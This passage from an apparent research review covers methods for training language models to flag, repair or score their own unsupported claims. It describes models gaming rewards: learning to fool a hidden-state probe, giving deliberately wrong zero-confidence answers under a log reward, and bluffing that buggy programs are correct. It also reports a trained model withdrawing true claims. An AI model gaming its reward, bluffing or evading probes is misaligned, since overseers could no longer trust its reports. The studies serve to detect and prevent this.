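| Trained, one attempt per repair | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57% |
| Trained, best of 32 attempts | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58% |

Monitoring alone could therefore achieve more than half of the reduction. Supervised fine-tuning on the repair data reached 39% in a single run, so reinforcement learning added some benefit beyond imitation.

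The effect on later text is surprisingly large, given that the untrained Gemma's repairs resolved only about a fifth of the errors the probes caught. Even failed repairs seem to reduce errors in the text that follows. Prasad and colleagues suspect that reading the repairs changes the model's beliefs as it writes. The drop in the number of claims per answer, from 63.6 to 59.1, is too small to explain much of the effect.

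The model fixed or properly retracted only about a third of the unsupported claims it was still making. With repairs in the text, the probes had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so they missed 44% of the unsupported claims. Of the errors they caught, the model fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

These results call for caution, partly because Gemini graded them with the same procedure that produced the training labels. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the model could have learned to match those errors. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

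### True claims that the model gives up

At a precision of 0.85, about one flagged claim in seven is true. When asked to reconsider these true claims, the original Gemma maintained 38% of them, while the trained model maintained almost none, because its reward scheme could give points for correcting or retracting a claim but not for maintaining one.

In these tests the loss was small, about one true claim per answer, but it would matter more for a model that makes fewer errors. Suppose only 4 claims in 100 are unsupported and the probes' detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. The probes would flag about 2.2 unsupported claims and 1.8 true ones, and the trained model would withdraw or rewrite nearly all of both.

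A wrong retraction can also spoil the rest of an answer. Asked about the US Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the trained model first corrected a detail about the government's raid. Later it wrote that it wasn't familiar with the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written. About 3% of answers had this problem. Prasad and colleagues expect that a stronger model, trained on text that already contains the repairs, would avoid this.

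### Whether the rewarded probe stays reliable

Rewarding a probe's score can make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to raise the score without improving its behaviour. The frozen copy guards against this. Training can change the model's own hidden states, but the probe reads the copy's, so the model can affect its score only through the text it writes. The penalty for unreadable text limits how the model can use that text to raise its score. Another penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. The researchers updated that version every 192 steps, so the penalty slows drift from the original model but doesn't prevent it.

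The safeguard seems to have worked over 360 steps. Gemini's grades of the repairs rose along with the probes' scores, which wouldn't happen if the model were only learning to fool the probes. Selecting attempts with the repair probes also worked equally well whether the probes read the trained model or the original one. When repairs were left out of the text, the flagging probes caught 61% of the trained model's unsupported claims, compared with 62% for the original model. However, the model was never rewarded for making a claim look supported to the flagging probes, so this result is only weak evidence that a probe would stay accurate if the model were rewarded for fooling it.

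A frozen copy can't stop the model from finding sentences that score well without repairing anything. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might lead to this, and leave the problem for future work.

Paying Gemini to search the web for every reward would have cost about $344,000 over the first 300 steps, by the researchers' estimate, while the probes cost about $3,800. Asking Gemma to grade its own repairs in words is also cheap, but a policy trained on those grades in an earlier version of the project made more unsupported claims than before. The grades did not reliably separate good repairs from bad ones. When the original Gemma wrote 256 attempts at each repair, using the probes to choose among them resolved about 34% of caught errors, while using Gemma's own grades resolved 22%.

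### Rewarding an accurate confidence score

A model can instead learn to report how likely its answer is to be right, leaving the reader or another program to decide what to do. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to end each answer with a confidence p between 0 and 1. The reward is

2p − p² if the answer is right

−p² if the answer is wrong

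Let q be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is then

q(2p − p²) + (1 − q)(−p²) = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

In the last form, the term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. If the year 1912 has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for stating 1.0 and 0.27 for stating 0.3.

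The best possible average reward is q², where q is the model's chance of being right, so the model is still rewarded for finding good answers. This isn't true of every reward that favours accurate confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 + ln p and a wrong one earns ln(1 − p), where p is the model's stated confidence. For any given answer, the model still does best by stating its true chance of being right. But if that chance is 30%, it earns −0.31 on average, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

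*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found this failure in a toy prediction task. A model trained with a logarithmic reward gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, with a calibration error of 0.00 and an accuracy of zero. With the quadratic reward, the model got 34.4% right and had a calibration error of 0.02. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the quadratic reward for a right answer as 1 − (p − 1)², which equals Guo and colleagues' 2p − p².

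Training greatly reduced Llama's overconfidence. Its average stated confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40, close to its accuracy, which rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.05, although in the paper's other overall tests it ended between 0.04 and 0.13. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

A model could get much of that improvement by stating 0.36 for everything, so it matters whether the scores also separate right answers from wrong ones. They do this better after training. On questions where the trained model gave a confidence of at least 0.7, its attempts were right 78% of the time, up from 24%. On questions where it gave a confidence below 0.3, they were right 10% of the time.

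Guo and colleagues also compared the method with simpler ones on 500 questions that require combining facts:

| Method | Right answers | Calibration error | Wrong answers rated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5% | 0.36 | 88.5% |
| Asking whether its answer is true | 24.4% | 0.34 | 39.7% |
| Rescaling the scores | 24.5% | 0.19 | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning on target scores | 21.1% | 0.23 | 7.3% |
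| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.04 | 3.2% |

Fine-tuning also removed most of the overconfident errors, along with some right answers. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

### A marker for uncertain steps

A score at the end of an answer can't show which step went wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore trained another version of Llama to write a special marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. Asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born, this model correctly named the founder as Alice Paul and then wrote the marker where it needed her birthplace. A system could search for that one fact before the model answers.

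The rewards put the four possible outcomes in order:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, no marker | 5 |
| Right answer, marker | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer, marker | 0 |
| Wrong answer, no marker | −2 |

An answer with more than two markers also loses points. With these values, if the chance of a right answer is q, the model scores 3.5q on average with the marker and 5q − 2(1 − q), or 7q − 2, without it. The marker therefore raises the average score when q is below 4/7, or about 57%. A developer who wanted fewer markers could lower this threshold by reducing the penalty for an unmarked error.

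On 1,100 test questions, a system that combined the marker with a hidden-state probe sent 88.2% of the trained model's wrong answers to retrieval, compared with 15.1% for the original model. The 88.2% figure is hard to reconcile with other counts in the paper. The probe acts only where the model has written a marker, and by those counts only 73% to 76% of wrong answers had one. The increase is large whichever figure is right.

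Across a wider set of factual questions, training raised the share of wrong answers with a marker from about 46% to 82%, but it also raised the share of right answers with a marker from 3% to 36%. Some of the markers on right answers concern side issues. For example, the model correctly answered that England last won the World Cup in 1966, but added a marker because it found the phrase "last time" unclear. The model also leaves errors unmarked when it fails to detect them. It said that a refusal in show-jumping incurs four faults and added no marker, when the reference answer was three.

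Guo and colleagues then let each trained model search once when its confidence score was low or its marker appeared. Over 2,500 questions, the model with the confidence score got 41.6% right while searching on 48% of them, and the model with the marker got 40.9% right while searching on 61%. The original model got 28.4% right when it searched on every question. Training also improved how the models answered, so better-chosen searches can't account for all of that difference. For instance, the original model often failed to give a final answer in the required form. Testing the trained models with a search on every question would have separated the two effects.

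### Following a target set by the user

Training with fixed penalties gives a model one confidence threshold, but users need different ones. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to follow a confidence target t stated in the prompt. It starts from Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule for tests, which gives 1 for a right answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one.

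In an earlier attempt with this reward, the model behaved the same way whatever the target. He and colleagues trace the failure to a step in standard GRPO, which divides each response's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. With a target of 50%, they earn 1 and −1, and the division leaves them at 1 and −1. With a target of 90%, they earn 1 and −9. The average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so they again end up at 1 and −1, and the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty affects the result only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups are rare.

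Leaving out the division keeps the penalty, but groups with high targets then dominate training. To control this, the researchers multiply all the rewards for a target by (1 − t)^b and gradually raise b from 0 to 1. When b reaches 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one earns −t. Multiplying every reward for a target by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best, so the model should still answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

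With Qwen3-4B-Base, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, on average over eight sets of questions. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Per 100 questions, the higher target led to roughly 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones.

### Confessions

A model may also admit a problem in a separate report after its answer. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-5 Thinking to write such a report, called a confession, on request. It covers how well the answer followed the model's instructions and policies. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

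The tests covered four kinds of failure, including hallucination. Across these tests, the model often confessed when its answer contained a lie or hid a shortcoming, and training improved this modestly.

A confession can cover only the faults the model detects. Gemma 3 27B endorsed most of its own wrong trivia answers, and an honest confession from such a model would omit those errors. The method may work better for agents' reports, because a model that claims to have run the tests can check that claim against a record of its actions. The reader benefits only if the application shows the confession or acts on it.

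### How training affects the signals themselves

Training can also change the confidence signals that a developer already uses. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data in three ways: fine-tuning, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. On seven tasks, they measured the model's confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer.

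| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Fine-tuning improved both discrimination and calibration. Xie and colleagues argue that it teaches a model to match frequencies. If 60% of similar answers in the training data are right, the model does best by giving "Yes" a probability of 60%. If training simply rewarded correct verdicts, "Yes" would receive a higher average reward than "No" for these answers, so training would push its probability towards 100%. The quadratic reward avoids this because the model outputs its confidence as a number and receives the highest average reward when that number is accurate.

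In Xie and colleagues' experiments, GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged and DPO lowered it slightly. Calibration error fell with both, partly because accuracy rose. These results are milder than the paper's conclusion that GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable. However, the starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so any damage from that stage was already present. Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of fine-tuning after reinforcement learning to restore the confidence signal.

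A badly chosen reward can also teach a model to state things it has grounds to doubt. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards for verdicts that nobody can check. In one experiment, a model earns b for calling a program correct, even if the program has a bug that the tests miss. It earns r for reporting a bug, but only if it provides an input that makes the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability p when there is a bug, reporting the bug earns pr on average, so the model earns more by calling the buggy program correct whenever pr is less than b.

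This rule predicted the results well in tests on logic puzzles, two code models and school maths. No run in which pr was greater than b ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Some runs just below that point also recovered, because the model got better at finding proof before bluffing took over. In the maths test, the unchecked verdict was "I don't know", so the rule means that too large a reward for abstaining teaches a model to stop answering.

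Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily causes the opposite error. When pr was three times b, the two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct and reported bugs in the rest. When its reward favoured repairs, Gemma similarly gave up nearly every true claim the probes had flagged.

Bottman and Oblomkov also examined models that had learned to bluff in one of the logic-puzzle settings. A linear probe they had fitted before the training, and had not used in the reward, could still recover the right verdict from the models' hidden states. The training had changed what the models wrote without removing the information that contradicted it, so a probe could still have flagged the bluff.
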